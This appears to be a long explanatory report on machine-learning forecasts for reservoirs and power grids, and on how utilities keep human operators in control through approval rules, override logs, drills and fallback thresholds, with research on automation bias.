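The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large federal dams in the West, is testing HydroForecast, a model from the company Upstream Tech that relies much more on machine learning. It predicts hourly river flow for the next ten days and daily flow for up to a year. Read, Frans and colleagues (2025) report in *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions* that it is running at 20 sites in 13 basins. Staff can use it, for example, for flood control at Folsom Lake in California or for scheduling power generation at Lake Estes in Colorado.

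According to Upstream Tech, the model learns how river flow relates to satellite observations, weather forecasts and the characteristics of each river basin. It still depends on physical weather models to forecast rain, so it mainly replaces the third step of the forecasting process used for Lake Mendocino.

River models of this kind are commonly built on a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which CW3E describes as highly accurate at simulating streamflow. These models must account for weather from months earlier, because snow that falls in December may not reach a reservoir until May. By contrast, the convolutional network described for Hydro-Québec's load uses only about the previous ten days of data.

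An LSTM reads the weather one day at a time and keeps a set of numbers, called cell states, that it passes from each day to the next. For each cell it calculates

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

output(t) = o(t) × tanh( c(t) )

Here c is the cell state, g is new information from the day's weather, and tanh squeezes its input to between −1 and 1. The other three terms are gates, with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of yesterday's state to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the new information to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the state affects today's flow. The network calculates all three gates from the day's weather and its own output from the day before, using weights learned in training.

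A cell that has come to track snow might behave like this:

| Period | Gates | Cell state at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December storm | f = 1, i = 1, g = 0.6 | 0.60 |
| January storm | f = 1, i = 1, g = 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Cold, dry weeks | f = 1, i = 0 | 0.90 |
| Ten warm days in April | f = 0.9, i = 0 | 0.31 |

In winter the output gate stays near zero, so the stored snow adds almost nothing to the predicted flow. In April the gate opens, and the network predicts high flow even on a day without rain. Another cell might track soil moisture with a forget gate of about 0.95, so the effect of a wet day halves in about two weeks. The network then predicts a larger flood from a storm on soaked ground than from the same storm on dry ground.

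During training, the network receives only its inputs and the flow that followed, and it learns to store whatever helps predict that flow, without anyone labeling a cell "snow" or "soil". To make a forecast, the network first runs through months of past weather to build up its cell states, then continues with the forecast weather for the days ahead.

Upstream Tech trains one model on many hundreds of river basins, then adjusts it to each site. This may help when a river has no extreme flood in its own records, because some of the other basins will have had one. PJM had a similar problem in Winter Storm Elliott, when its records contained nothing like the weather that arrived.

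### What the forecasting contest measured

The Bureau became interested in HydroForecast through a contest, the Streamflow Forecast Rodeo. It launched the Rodeo with several partners in August 2020 to see whether machine learning could beat the usual ten-day forecasts, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Streamflow Forecast Rodeo* (2020). A hydropower industry group ran a companion evaluation of existing forecasting services. Participants submitted forecasts every day for a year, and RTI International, a research institute, scored them against the flow that followed. This is a much better test than one on past data, because nobody could adjust a model to fit flows that had not happened yet.

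Most of the published figures come from the winner, Upstream Tech. Its chief executive, Moutenot (2025), writes in *HydroForecast outperforms the competition* that HydroForecast came first in 23 of 25 categories across 19 sites in the United States and Canada, and that it beat the next best model by 41% during the snowmelt season in the West.

The 23 wins are not fully independent. Each region had five categories, including all scores, high flows, the first days of the forecast and the last days, and a model that did well overall would probably win several of them for the same reason. Moutenot also does not say which measure of error the 41% refers to.

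The Bureau's own account, the Department of the Interior's *Data Driven Streamflow Forecasting* (2024), confirms that Upstream Tech was the top performer and reports that "numerous" machine learning methods beat the benchmark forecasts, but it gives no figures. Moutenot stresses that some competitors' AI models did worse than traditional ones, and that physically based models beat purely statistical ones. Both accounts can be true if results varied widely among the AI entries. The contest is good evidence for HydroForecast as it was in 2021, but much weaker evidence for machine learning in general.

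Upstream Tech then won a contract to supply forecasts across the Bureau's regions, according to its announcement, *Reclamation and HydroForecast* (2025). Read and colleagues, who include Bureau staff, wrote in December 2025 that the evaluation would take two years. The Bureau has not yet published accuracy scores for the 20 sites.

### The floods of December 2025

That month a series of atmospheric rivers hit the Pacific Northwest after a severe drought. Read and colleagues show HydroForecast's predictions for two reservoirs in Washington State, Bumping and Rimrock. A week before the peak, the forecasts indicated that more water would flow into one reservoir than it had room for.

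Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) reports that the forecasts allowed operators to manage spillways and coordinate with people downstream, whereas Read and colleagues do not describe what the operators did. Johnson, also writing for the company, reports in *HydroForecast provides critical decision support during a month of historic atmospheric rivers* (2026) that the model identified peaks at several customers' sites up to ten days ahead, four days before the official river forecast centre did.

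These examples all come from a flood that happened, so they don't show how often the model gives false alarms. A model that predicted a flood every few weeks would also have predicted this one, but operators would have learned to ignore it. The Bureau's evaluation therefore needs to count both false alarms and correct warnings, and compare them with the official forecasts' record over the same period.

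Operators also need to know which part of the forecast to use. The charts in Read and colleagues show an average and a range that should contain the actual flow half the time. If the misses fall equally above and below the range, the flow will exceed it one time in four. An operator who wants to guard against a one-in-ten flood needs a figure higher than the top of that range.

### Should the operator release 20 million cubic metres?

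A hypothetical reservoir has 50 million cubic metres of free space. The forecast inflow from the coming storm is 40 million, with a one-in-ten chance of 70 million or more. The operator can release 20 million now or keep that water.

| | 40 million arrives | 70 million arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release nothing | 10 million of space left, no water lost | 20 million too much, and it floods land downstream |
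| Release 20 million first | 30 million of space left, 20 million of water given up | Reservoir exactly full |

If 70 million arrives, the reservoir still fills, so the release wastes no water. If 80 million arrives, the inflow still exceeds the remaining space by 10 million.

To compare the two choices, the operator has to put a value on each loss. Treat the forecast as having only two outcomes, 40 million with a chance of 90% and 70 million with a chance of 10%. On average, the release is worth making if

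0.1 × flood damage avoided > 0.9 × value of the water given up

so the flood damage has to be more than nine times the value of the water. At $0.20 per cubic metre, the 20 million is worth $4 million, and the operator should release it if the flood would do more than $36 million of damage.

The $0.20 and the $36 million do not come from the forecast. The water is worth less in December because later storms may replace it. April may be the last chance to fill the reservoir before summer, so the same forecast could justify keeping the water then. The losses also fall on different people, and averaging them hides the fact that a farmer whose fields flood gains nothing from a city's secure water supply.

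Experience at Lake Mendocino revealed values that nobody had written down. Engineers designed the dam expecting water to go over its emergency spillway in floods rarer than about one in 50 years, but operators would regard any such spill as a failure. The team also learned that keeping the lake high in spring cuts off a campground that matters to the local economy.

The one-in-ten chance may be wrong too. If the real chance is 5%, the flood damage must exceed 19 times the value of the water, or $76 million. If it is 20%, the damage need only exceed four times that value, or $16 million. A flood that would do $50 million of damage justifies the release at 20% but not at 5%. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, propose methods for this kind of deep uncertainty, which generally look for a plan that does reasonably well across a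 range of assumptions. They say applying these methods to decisions made over a few days is new.

Sometimes the best choice is to wait. If the river below the dam can safely carry 10 million cubic metres a day, releasing the extra water takes two days. With the storm five days off, the operator can watch three more days of forecasts before deciding. The operator can wait longer if the outlet is larger or the reservoir holds less extra water, which is one reason to limit how much extra it may hold.

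Software that recommends releases needs such judgments built in. When the Lake Mendocino team set a tolerated risk for each day ahead, it decided in advance how much flood risk to accept for the sake of more water.

### Releases for wetlands in Australia

Dam managers in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin release water to flood wetlands that would otherwise dry out. They can save water by timing a release to meet a natural rise in the tributaries downstream, so that the combined flow is high enough to reach the wetlands. If the tributaries bring more water than forecast, the combined flow can flood private land.

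Managers on the Murrumbidgee River may not make environmental releases that take the flow at the town of Wagga Wagga above 22,000 million litres a day, according to the NSW Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Proposed environmental water releases in the Murrumbidgee*. The department proposes to raise this limit to 40,000. Suppose the tributaries are forecast to bring 9,000 and managers release 12,000, for a total of 21,000. If the tributaries bring 15,000 instead, the flow reaches 27,000, 5,000 over the current limit, and the water from the dam is already on its way by the time managers see the error.

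Ng and Robertson (2025) studied this problem for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *Risk mitigation and human judgment in environmental watering under forecast uncertainty*. They built a probabilistic river forecast, connected it to software that chooses releases, and simulated thousands of watering decisions on the Murrumbidgee with and without measures to limit the risk. They paid particular attention to 2010, when flows were among the highest on record.

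They conclude that forecasts should be combined with risk limits and human decisions, because accuracy remains poor for extreme events despite recent advances in AI. People can take account of things outside the forecast, such as ground that is already soaked or a gauge on one tributary that has been reading low.

The evidence about human judgment is weaker than the title suggests. Ng and Robertson simulated the risk measures but only discuss human judgment. They did not have river managers make decisions with and without the software, so the study can't show how often people would improve on the software's choices or make them worse. Their abstract gives no figures for how much the risk measures helped. Human adjustments need testing as well, because PJM's staff lowered a forecast that was already too low during Winter Storm Elliott.

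### Who is responsible for a release

In the United States, responsibility for a release depends on who runs the dam and how high the water is. At Lake Mendocino, Sonoma Water decides releases while the level is within the water supply pool. When the level is above the guide curve, the Corps' San Francisco District decides, and it kept that responsibility during the trials.

The Corps also writes the flood rules for many dams it does not run. The federal regulation *Water control management* (eCFR) makes the agency that operates such a dam responsible for complying with them. If the two agencies can't agree on a plan, the Corps' version applies until they do, according to the text on FindLaw. For instance, the Bureau of Reclamation runs Foss Dam in Oklahoma, but when water is in the flood pool, the Bureau must operate the flood outlets under the direction of a Corps engineer (eCFR, *Foss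 Dam and Reservoir, Washita River, Oklahoma*).

Operators usually need permission to depart from an approved plan. For dams under the Corps' flood rules, the Corps' chief or a representative can authorise or order a deviation when conditions call for one. The Corps distinguishes emergency, unplanned and planned deviations. In its South Pacific Division, which includes California, a planned deviation counts as minor if it changes the water level by no more than two feet or storage by no more than 5%. A minor deviation should normally last no more than ten days. At Lake Mendocino, the 5% limit is 5,825 acre-feet, half the FIRO buffer.

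Larger deviations are classed as major and require a risk study and some environmental review. The Lake Mendocino team requested its first major deviation on 1 November 2017 and received approval exactly a year later, too late for the winter it had planned for. Operators can therefore use planned major deviations to test a new rule, but not to respond to an unexpected storm five days away.

The Corps' rules have formally covered the use of forecasts since 2016, when the Corps added a sentence that Talbot and Yeates (2026) quote in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*. It allows staff to use forecasts to plan ahead, but says releases should follow the approved plan and observed conditions "to the extent practicable", which leaves some room for judgment. The revised manual for Lake Mendocino gives operators a firmer basis for acting on forecasts, because the plan now includes keeping extra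 water when the forecast is dry.

These rules assign duties to agencies and to named offices within them, and buying a forecast does not transfer those duties to the seller. If HydroForecast predicts a flood a week ahead at a dam with rules like those at Foss, Bureau staff can lower the water supply pool, within their contracts and water rights. Once the water rises into the flood pool, they need direction from the Corps.

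## Why operators want people to keep the final decision

In most of the control rooms described so far, a person can reject what the software recommends. Engineers' associations and government agencies want utilities to keep it that way for decisions that could damage equipment or cut off customers. Some of their reasons are sound, but others are really arguments for better sensors, more reserve or more practice.

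### What the guidance recommends

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024, a few months after CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a longer report. The CIGRE report, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by Marot, Bessa and colleagues, covers five uses that can fit into an operator's daily work: forecasting wind and solar output, checking whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, sorting alarms and drafting reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines.

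Marot and colleagues' main worry about people is that they will rely too much on AI. Staff who take less part in decisions may understand less about how those decisions affect the grid. The concern comes from financial markets, where AI is already widespread and the World Economic Forum had raised it. In late 2022 and early 2023, Marot and colleagues surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, about where the industry was using or considering AI and what obstacles it faced.

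The most specific advice comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies. Seven countries took part. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance is voluntary, and its advice depends on what the AI does:

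| Use of AI | Advice |
| --- | --- |
| Recommending maintenance or other changes | Staff handle the recommendation through their existing procedure for changes |
| Changing control settings directly | Limit this unless a person is involved, and use safety thresholds or separate sensors to decide when that person steps in |
| Large language models | They "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" |
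| Any process that depends on AI | Keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control |

CISA is more cautious about direct control because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It also advises utilities to ask, before buying an AI system, whether an established tool would do the job.

### Seven reasons, tested

Models do badly in conditions that are missing from their training data, as PJM's did in Winter Storm Elliott. But people learn from experience too, and PJM's staff also misjudged that storm. In a rare event, a person can improve on the model only by using knowledge that doesn't come from past days, such as the fact that backup heaters run constantly in severe cold, and by thinking of it in time. Operators can more easily recognise that a day is unusual and hold extra reserve, because they can do that without knowing whether the forecast is too high or too low.

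**Faulty sensors.** Suppose the level sensor in a 10-million-litre tank sticks at 80%. If customers draw 500,000 litres an hour more than the pumps supply, the tank loses 3 million litres in six hours and falls to 50%, but software that relies only on the sensor will leave the pumps as they are. Comparing the flows with the level would show that the reading is impossible. A simple program could do this every minute and detect the fault sooner than an operator, but the operator can send somebody to look at the tank. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.

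Operators may know things that the model doesn't. This is a stronger reason for them to keep the final decision, especially when the facts come up once and at short notice. For example, a repair crew may still be working on a line that the database lists as ready for use. Utilities can turn regular events into inputs, as SA Water does with planned boundary closures, but they can't design an input for everything an operator might hear over the phone.

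**Unequal consequences of error.** Engineers can design a model to treat a shortfall as worse than a surplus. Training for the British reserve prototype penalised each megawatt of shortfall about 330 times as heavily as each megawatt of surplus. People have to choose that ratio, and their choice depends on how they value reliability and money. Software will probably then apply it more consistently than a tired operator would. The unequal consequences are therefore a good reason for people to set the target, but a weaker reason for them to approve each figure.

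Operators keep people in charge of the final decision partly for legal reasons, because regulators and courts need a person or an organisation that can answer for it. CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which means physical safety around equipment. But making someone responsible for a decision doesn't enable them to find an error in it. An operator who has to approve 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has 3.6 minutes for each if they do nothing else. Approving them at that rate makes the operator accountable but doesn't make the decisions much safer.

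**Cyberattack.** An attacker could tamper with a model, its data or the software around it. An operator may notice a strange recommendation, but not if the attacker has also changed the measurements on the screen. A better reason to leave the decision to a person is that an advisory system can work without permanent access to the control network. CISA prefers designs of this kind, which send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access back in. An attacker who takes over an advisory system still has to persuade a person to carry out a false recommendation, whereas one who takes over an automatic controller can move the equipment directly.

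Operators want people to keep the final decision partly so that staff can run the system if the software stops. Staff can do that only if they stay in practice, and approving recommendations gives them limited practice because the software has already done the hard part. A utility that leaves the final decision to staff for this reason also needs to have them solve problems without the software.

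### When approval makes a decision safer

Requiring a person's approval stops some bad recommendations, but it also stops some good ones. A simple model shows when the exchange is worth making. Approval lowers the average loss if

e × d × L > (1 − e) × f × M

where

- e is the chance that a recommendation is wrong;
- d is the chance that the operator rejects a wrong one;
- f is the chance that the operator rejects a right one;
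- L is the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation;
- M is the loss from rejecting a right one.

The formula assumes that the operator finds an acceptable alternative after rejecting a wrong recommendation, and it leaves out the cost of the operator's time.

If software is wrong 2% of the time, and an operator rejects 90% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones, the operator will block a wrong action in 1.8% of cases and a right one in 4.9%. Requiring approval therefore helps if carrying out a wrong action does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a right one. Cutting off a neighbourhood by mistake could easily be that much worse than waiting a few minutes to confirm the order. For a car charger, both losses are small and may be about equal, so requiring approval would do more harm than good.

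| Chance that the software is wrong | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | L must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 2.7 × M |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 8.2 × M |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 28 × M |
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.5% | 2.8 × M |

As the software improves, it makes fewer bad recommendations for operators to catch, so requiring their approval becomes harder to justify unless they also reject fewer good ones. Approval may still be justified to prevent rare disasters, because carrying out a bad recommendation may do thousands of times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

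Whether an operator can tell good recommendations from bad ones depends on four conditions:

1. **Time.** The operator can examine the recommendation and choose something else before it is too late to act.
2. **Information.** The operator has evidence that doesn't come from the same model and the same data.
3. **Skill.** The operator could work out a reasonable answer without the software.
4. **Authority.** The operator may refuse without waiting for a manager, and won't be punished for a sensible refusal that turns out badly.

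All four conditions have to hold at once. An operator with three free hours still can't find an error in the temperature forecast if every screen in the room shows that same forecast.

### Four hours and two seconds

At 14:00, software predicts that a power line will be overloaded at 18:00. It recommends opening a breaker in a substation so that some of the power takes another route. Operators have up to four hours to consider the recommendation, unlike on the morning when Britain lost 1,400 MW from the Norwegian cable.

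| Condition | Overload expected in four hours | Sudden loss of a cable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Enough to compare several plans | Frequency fell to 49.59 Hz in two seconds |
| Information | New forecasts, a simulation, a call to the substation | Alarms whose cause may not yet be clear |
| Skill | Operators regularly solve such problems | Operators know the remedy but can't apply it fast enough |
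| Authority | The operator can reject the plan | The operator is in charge but has no time to act |

With four hours to decide, the operator might call the substation, learn that a crew is working beside the breaker and pick another plan. At 17:55 the operator would probably have to accept the recommendation or fall back on a plan prepared earlier. So a utility can improve human control by having the software give its advice sooner.

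A sudden loss leaves too little time for a person to usefully approve the response, and a short circuit leaves even less. Protective relays, devices that measure current and voltage, can detect a short circuit and open a breaker in a fraction of a second. Grids have relied on them for generations. If an operator had to approve the relay's action first, the fault could destroy a transformer or spread to other lines. People instead control the relay by choosing its settings beforehand and investigating afterwards why it tripped. Companies that manage car chargers also supervise by setting limits in advance.

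The relays show that removing human approval can make a system safer. They are weaker evidence for letting a neural network act at the same speed, because its behaviour is harder to predict than a relay's. Limiting what the network can do helps. If it can change a voltage setting by at most 1%, and a conventional relay still protects the equipment, engineers can work out the most harm it could cause without understanding every calculation.

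### How automation bias works

An operator with automation bias may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that people can take the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when it results only from limits on what the system can detect or gaps in its training data. For example, if software that checks for overloaded lines has no data from one substation, an operator may assume the lines there are fine.

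Stein argues that even very accurate systems lead experts to check less and consider fewer explanations, so they are less likely to notice when the software fails. One reason is that checks rarely find an error. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong and a check takes ten minutes, staff spend about 83 hours checking for every error they could find. An operator who receives five recommendations a shift will see a wrong one about once in 100 shifts. After months of checks that find nothing, skipping one on a busy evening seems sensible, and it usually does no harm.

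A medical experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* shows how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

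*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in pathology. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger. The study reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right, so the chance of being misled by a wrong suggestion must have been higher.

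Whether a study finds automation bias depends partly on who takes part and what task they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

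That is encouraging for control rooms, where operators know the system and care about the result. But most experiments last hours or days, while an operator may use the same tool for years. A person who checks recommendations carefully in a laboratory may not do so after 1,000 good ones in a row.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also made fewer corrections. A control-room screen that accepts a plan with one click but requires six entries to change it would encourage operators to leave errors uncorrected.

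### How disuse erodes skill

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, though its guidance includes no measurements from utilities. This problem differs from automation bias, which can affect even an operator who is able to find the right answer. An operator who has lost those skills may distrust a recommendation and still have no better alternative.

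Forecasters can lose practice quickly as models improve. Ten forecasters who share 200 corrections a year make 20 each. If a better model cut the total by 95%, a fall like the one reported for Hydro-Québec's forecasting process, each would make only one. A new employee would then need 20 years to get the practice that colleagues used to get in one. The remaining cases would probably also be harder than average, since the model would handle the easy ones.

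The skill operators risk losing depends on which part of the task the software takes over. The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses an advisory system named GridOptions to deal with overloaded lines. Before its introduction, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), operators devised the remedies and carried them out. Now they can choose from plans that the software proposes. They still practise comparing plans and giving switching instructions, but may get less practice at devising plans themselves, which they will need to do if the software fails during an unusual fault.

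### Tests with grid and plant operators

GridOptions is also the subject of one of the few studies in a working control room. The software works up to 24 hours ahead, searching for several plans that would relieve an overload in different ways. It shows operators the evidence for and against each plan, so they don't have to just accept or reject one recommendation. Its designers hope this will make operators less likely to trust the software too much or too little.

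In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), all eight senior operators who used the tool completed 11 small tasks. Four finished without help, two asked a question only near the end, and two needed help more often. Three of the eight then worked on broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. These operators first looked at what would happen if they did nothing, found the overloaded hours and lines, and only then opened the alternatives. That order should help, because an operator who already understands the problem can better judge a proposed solution.

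| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Score | Operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success at the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

The workload score of zero comes from three people doing a few tasks in a test session. The researchers had chosen two of them because they did very well in the first round. Some of the researchers also work for TenneT. More importantly, the test included no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows that operators can use the tool and mostly like it, but not whether they would notice a bad plan.

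Other studies have tested how people respond to emergencies. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies. The researchers split them into four equal groups, each with a different combination of alarms and instructions. The instructions came on paper, on a screen or from an AI system that combined a model of likely causes with one trained by trial and error. The plant had 80 alarms, so that participants would face the flood of warnings that operators get in a real emergency.

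The group with paper instructions and alarms ranked by priority rated its instructions slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, so AI support did not get the highest rating. But these ratings are opinions, and Amazu and colleagues left the analysis of actual performance for later. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which reports another experiment in a simulated control room, found that AI support reduced the workload participants perceived and improved their awareness of the situation.

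A good test would measure both the decision and the person. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test for a neural network that suggests what to do if a piece of grid equipment fails. The researchers record how long the operator takes, how many changes they make and how far the simulated grid remains outside its limits. A chest strap measures variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises, and a questionnaire measures trust. So far, the researchers have tried the method on only one participant.

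None of these grid and plant studies reports how often operators accept wrong advice, the figure most needed to assess the case for human approval. The European research project AI4REALNET may help supply this figure. Its test plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and uses software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The tests cover power grids and railways, among other fields, and also measure workload and trust.

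### People can make good advice worse

The person making the final decision can also introduce errors, although much of the guidance treats that person as protection against the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Training people only to be suspicious could therefore make their decisions worse, by raising f in the formula along with d.

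*Putting a human in the loop* found that keeping a person involved increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy. Participants chose between advice from a person and equally accurate advice from an algorithm. When they were allowed to adjust the advice, the share choosing the algorithm rose by seven percentage points. They also felt more confident in the predictions they submitted. A utility could likewise mistake its staff's confidence in their adjustments for evidence that the adjustments help.

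These participants were not utility forecasters, who may have information that an experiment leaves out. But professionals can also make a forecast worse, as PJM's did before Winter Storm Elliott. That case doesn't show how often this happens, because reports seldom mention the many adjustments that helped on ordinary days.

Showing people more about the software does not always help either. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested two kinds of explanation. When participants saw the reasoning behind the advice, they used it more accurately, reached correct decisions sooner and felt less workload. Seeing how confident the software was in each case had no net benefit. Low confidence led participants to reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice.

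This supports the breakdown of each recommendation on Britain's adjustable reserve dashboard, as long as engineers can understand it quickly. It also suggests that a low-confidence warning should give engineers something to check, such as the name of a weather station that has stopped reporting.

### Logging overrides

A utility can find out whether its staff improve on its software by recording every recommendation, what the operator did and what happened. The invented log below covers four days on which an operator changed a load forecast.

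| Day | Software (MW) | Operator (MW) | Actual load (MW) | Software's miss (MW) | Operator's miss (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24,000 | 24,600 | 24,800 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 22,500 | 22,000 | 22,700 | 200 | 700 |
| 3 | 23,800 | 24,300 | 24,100 | 300 | 200 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 20,700 | 21,100 | 100 | 400 |
| Average | | | | 350 | 375 |

The operator's changes made the forecast slightly worse on average, because the two reductions hurt accuracy more than the two increases helped. Four days are too few to establish a pattern, but if the same thing happened over a year, the utility could ask for a second opinion before anyone lowered a forecast. The average also doesn't show that the operator prevented the largest miss, which may have been worth more than the other three days together.

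A rejected plan is harder to judge than a changed forecast, because nobody sees what the plan would have done. Engineers can simulate it afterwards with that day's measurements. They should also simulate a random sample of accepted plans, since a log of overrides leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

If operators must write an explanation to override a recommendation but not to accept one, they will accept more recommendations when they are tired. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "crew on site" or "bad sensor", takes seconds and makes the records easier to analyse later. CISA wants the logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what made a change.

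### Practising without the software

Drills can measure how often operators catch bad recommendations, which a log can't, because the trainers know which recommendations are wrong. In a simulator, they might give an operator 20 bad plans mixed with several hundred good ones. If the operator rejects 18 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Pooling results from the whole team gives a better estimate. The drill needs the good plans too, because an operator who rejected everything would score 100% on the bad ones.

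Research in nursing supports testing people and software together. Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged ten past patient cases. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that good software and a short training course are not enough. The researchers want tests to cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance. For a utility, the mediocre case may be the most useful to rehearse, because a forecast that is 4% too low looks normal, while staff will notice a forecast of zero load at once.

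Staff should do some drills without the software. Once a month, forecasters could prepare a day's forecast by hand before seeing the model's, then compare both with the actual load. Operators could restore a simulated grid after a power cut using only meters and a telephone. These drills keep staff able to produce answers themselves and let managers find out before an emergency who needs more practice.

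### Deciding beforehand when to stop using the model

An operator in the middle of a storm shouldn't have to work out whether the model has become unreliable. CISA advises utilities to set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI, for instance when performance falls below a required level. For a load forecast, the rules might be:

- If the average error over the past 24 hours exceeds 4%, switch to the older model. Return only after the new model's error has stayed below 2% for two days.
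- If an important input is missing or hasn't changed for an hour, alert the operator and use a backup source.
- If the forecast temperature is outside the range in the training data, hold more reserve and call in an experienced forecaster.

The gap between 4% and 2% stops the system from switching back and forth every few hours. These numbers are illustrative, and a utility would have to test its own on past data. Staff will keep abandoning a good model because of ordinary bad days if the threshold is too low, and will switch too late to prevent damage if it is too high.

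A recent-error rule would have triggered too late for a storm like Elliott, because a model can be accurate until the night the cold arrives. The temperature rule could warn operators days earlier. It has them add reserve instead of switching to the older model, which may not have been trained on such cold either, so its forecast could also be bad.

A fallback also has to work when it is needed, so staff have to keep the older model's data up to date, remember how to run it and test switching to it from time to time. CISA tells utilities to add the steps for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system to their existing emergency procedures.

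## What regulators ask: New York's inventory and the EU's AI Act

So far, the logs, drills and fallback rules that protect against bad software have depended on each utility's own management. To check them, a regulator first has to know where utilities use AI, and there is little public information about that.

### How many utilities use AI

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reports that 12 of the 49 large US utilities in its survey had used AI. The researchers contacted 366 of the 493 systems that serve at least 100,000 people, and 13% gave usable answers. Even if the utilities that replied were typical, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. Some respondents may also have answered "no" without knowing that a supplier had built AI into their equipment. Of the 37 utilities that had not used AI or weren't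 sure, 25 planned to use it within five years or thought they might. They answered by late 2022, so those five years are nearly over.

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known figures for grids, from a survey of about 110 experts. Of these, 52% worked for grid operators and utilities, 22% for vendors and 26% in academia. Machine learning was important for running the power system, said 63% of respondents, and 50% had seen scattered interest across departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. Everyone in the sample already used or developed machine learning for grids, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many control rooms use it.

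The answers probably predate the paper, because the sample closely matches that of CIGRE's survey of late 2022 and early 2023 in size and make-up, and Marot and Bessa worked on both publications.

| Use | Already in use | Medium or high priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting load and local energy sources | 48% | 48% |
| Risk assessment | 9% | 65% |
| Grid monitoring | 8% | 65% |
| Unplanned emergencies | 5% | 60% |

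The gap between forecasting and everything else fits what Hydro-Québec, PJM and ERCOT have described. Sixty-five percent of respondents mentioned poor data or a lack of links between sources as an obstacle.

A 2025 report by Itron, cited by the technology company Introl, gives a much higher figure, with 41% of North American utilities having "fully integrated" AI, data analytics and "grid edge intelligence". Itron sells forecasting software, including the program ERCOT used during Winter Storm Elliott. The figure also combines three technologies, so a utility that analyses its smart-meter data might count. I don't read it as evidence that 41% of utilities let a model influence dispatch.

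### New York asks for a list

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water utilities use AI, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols. The first filings were due within 60 days, by 16 November, and utilities must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must also state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, which produces text or images.

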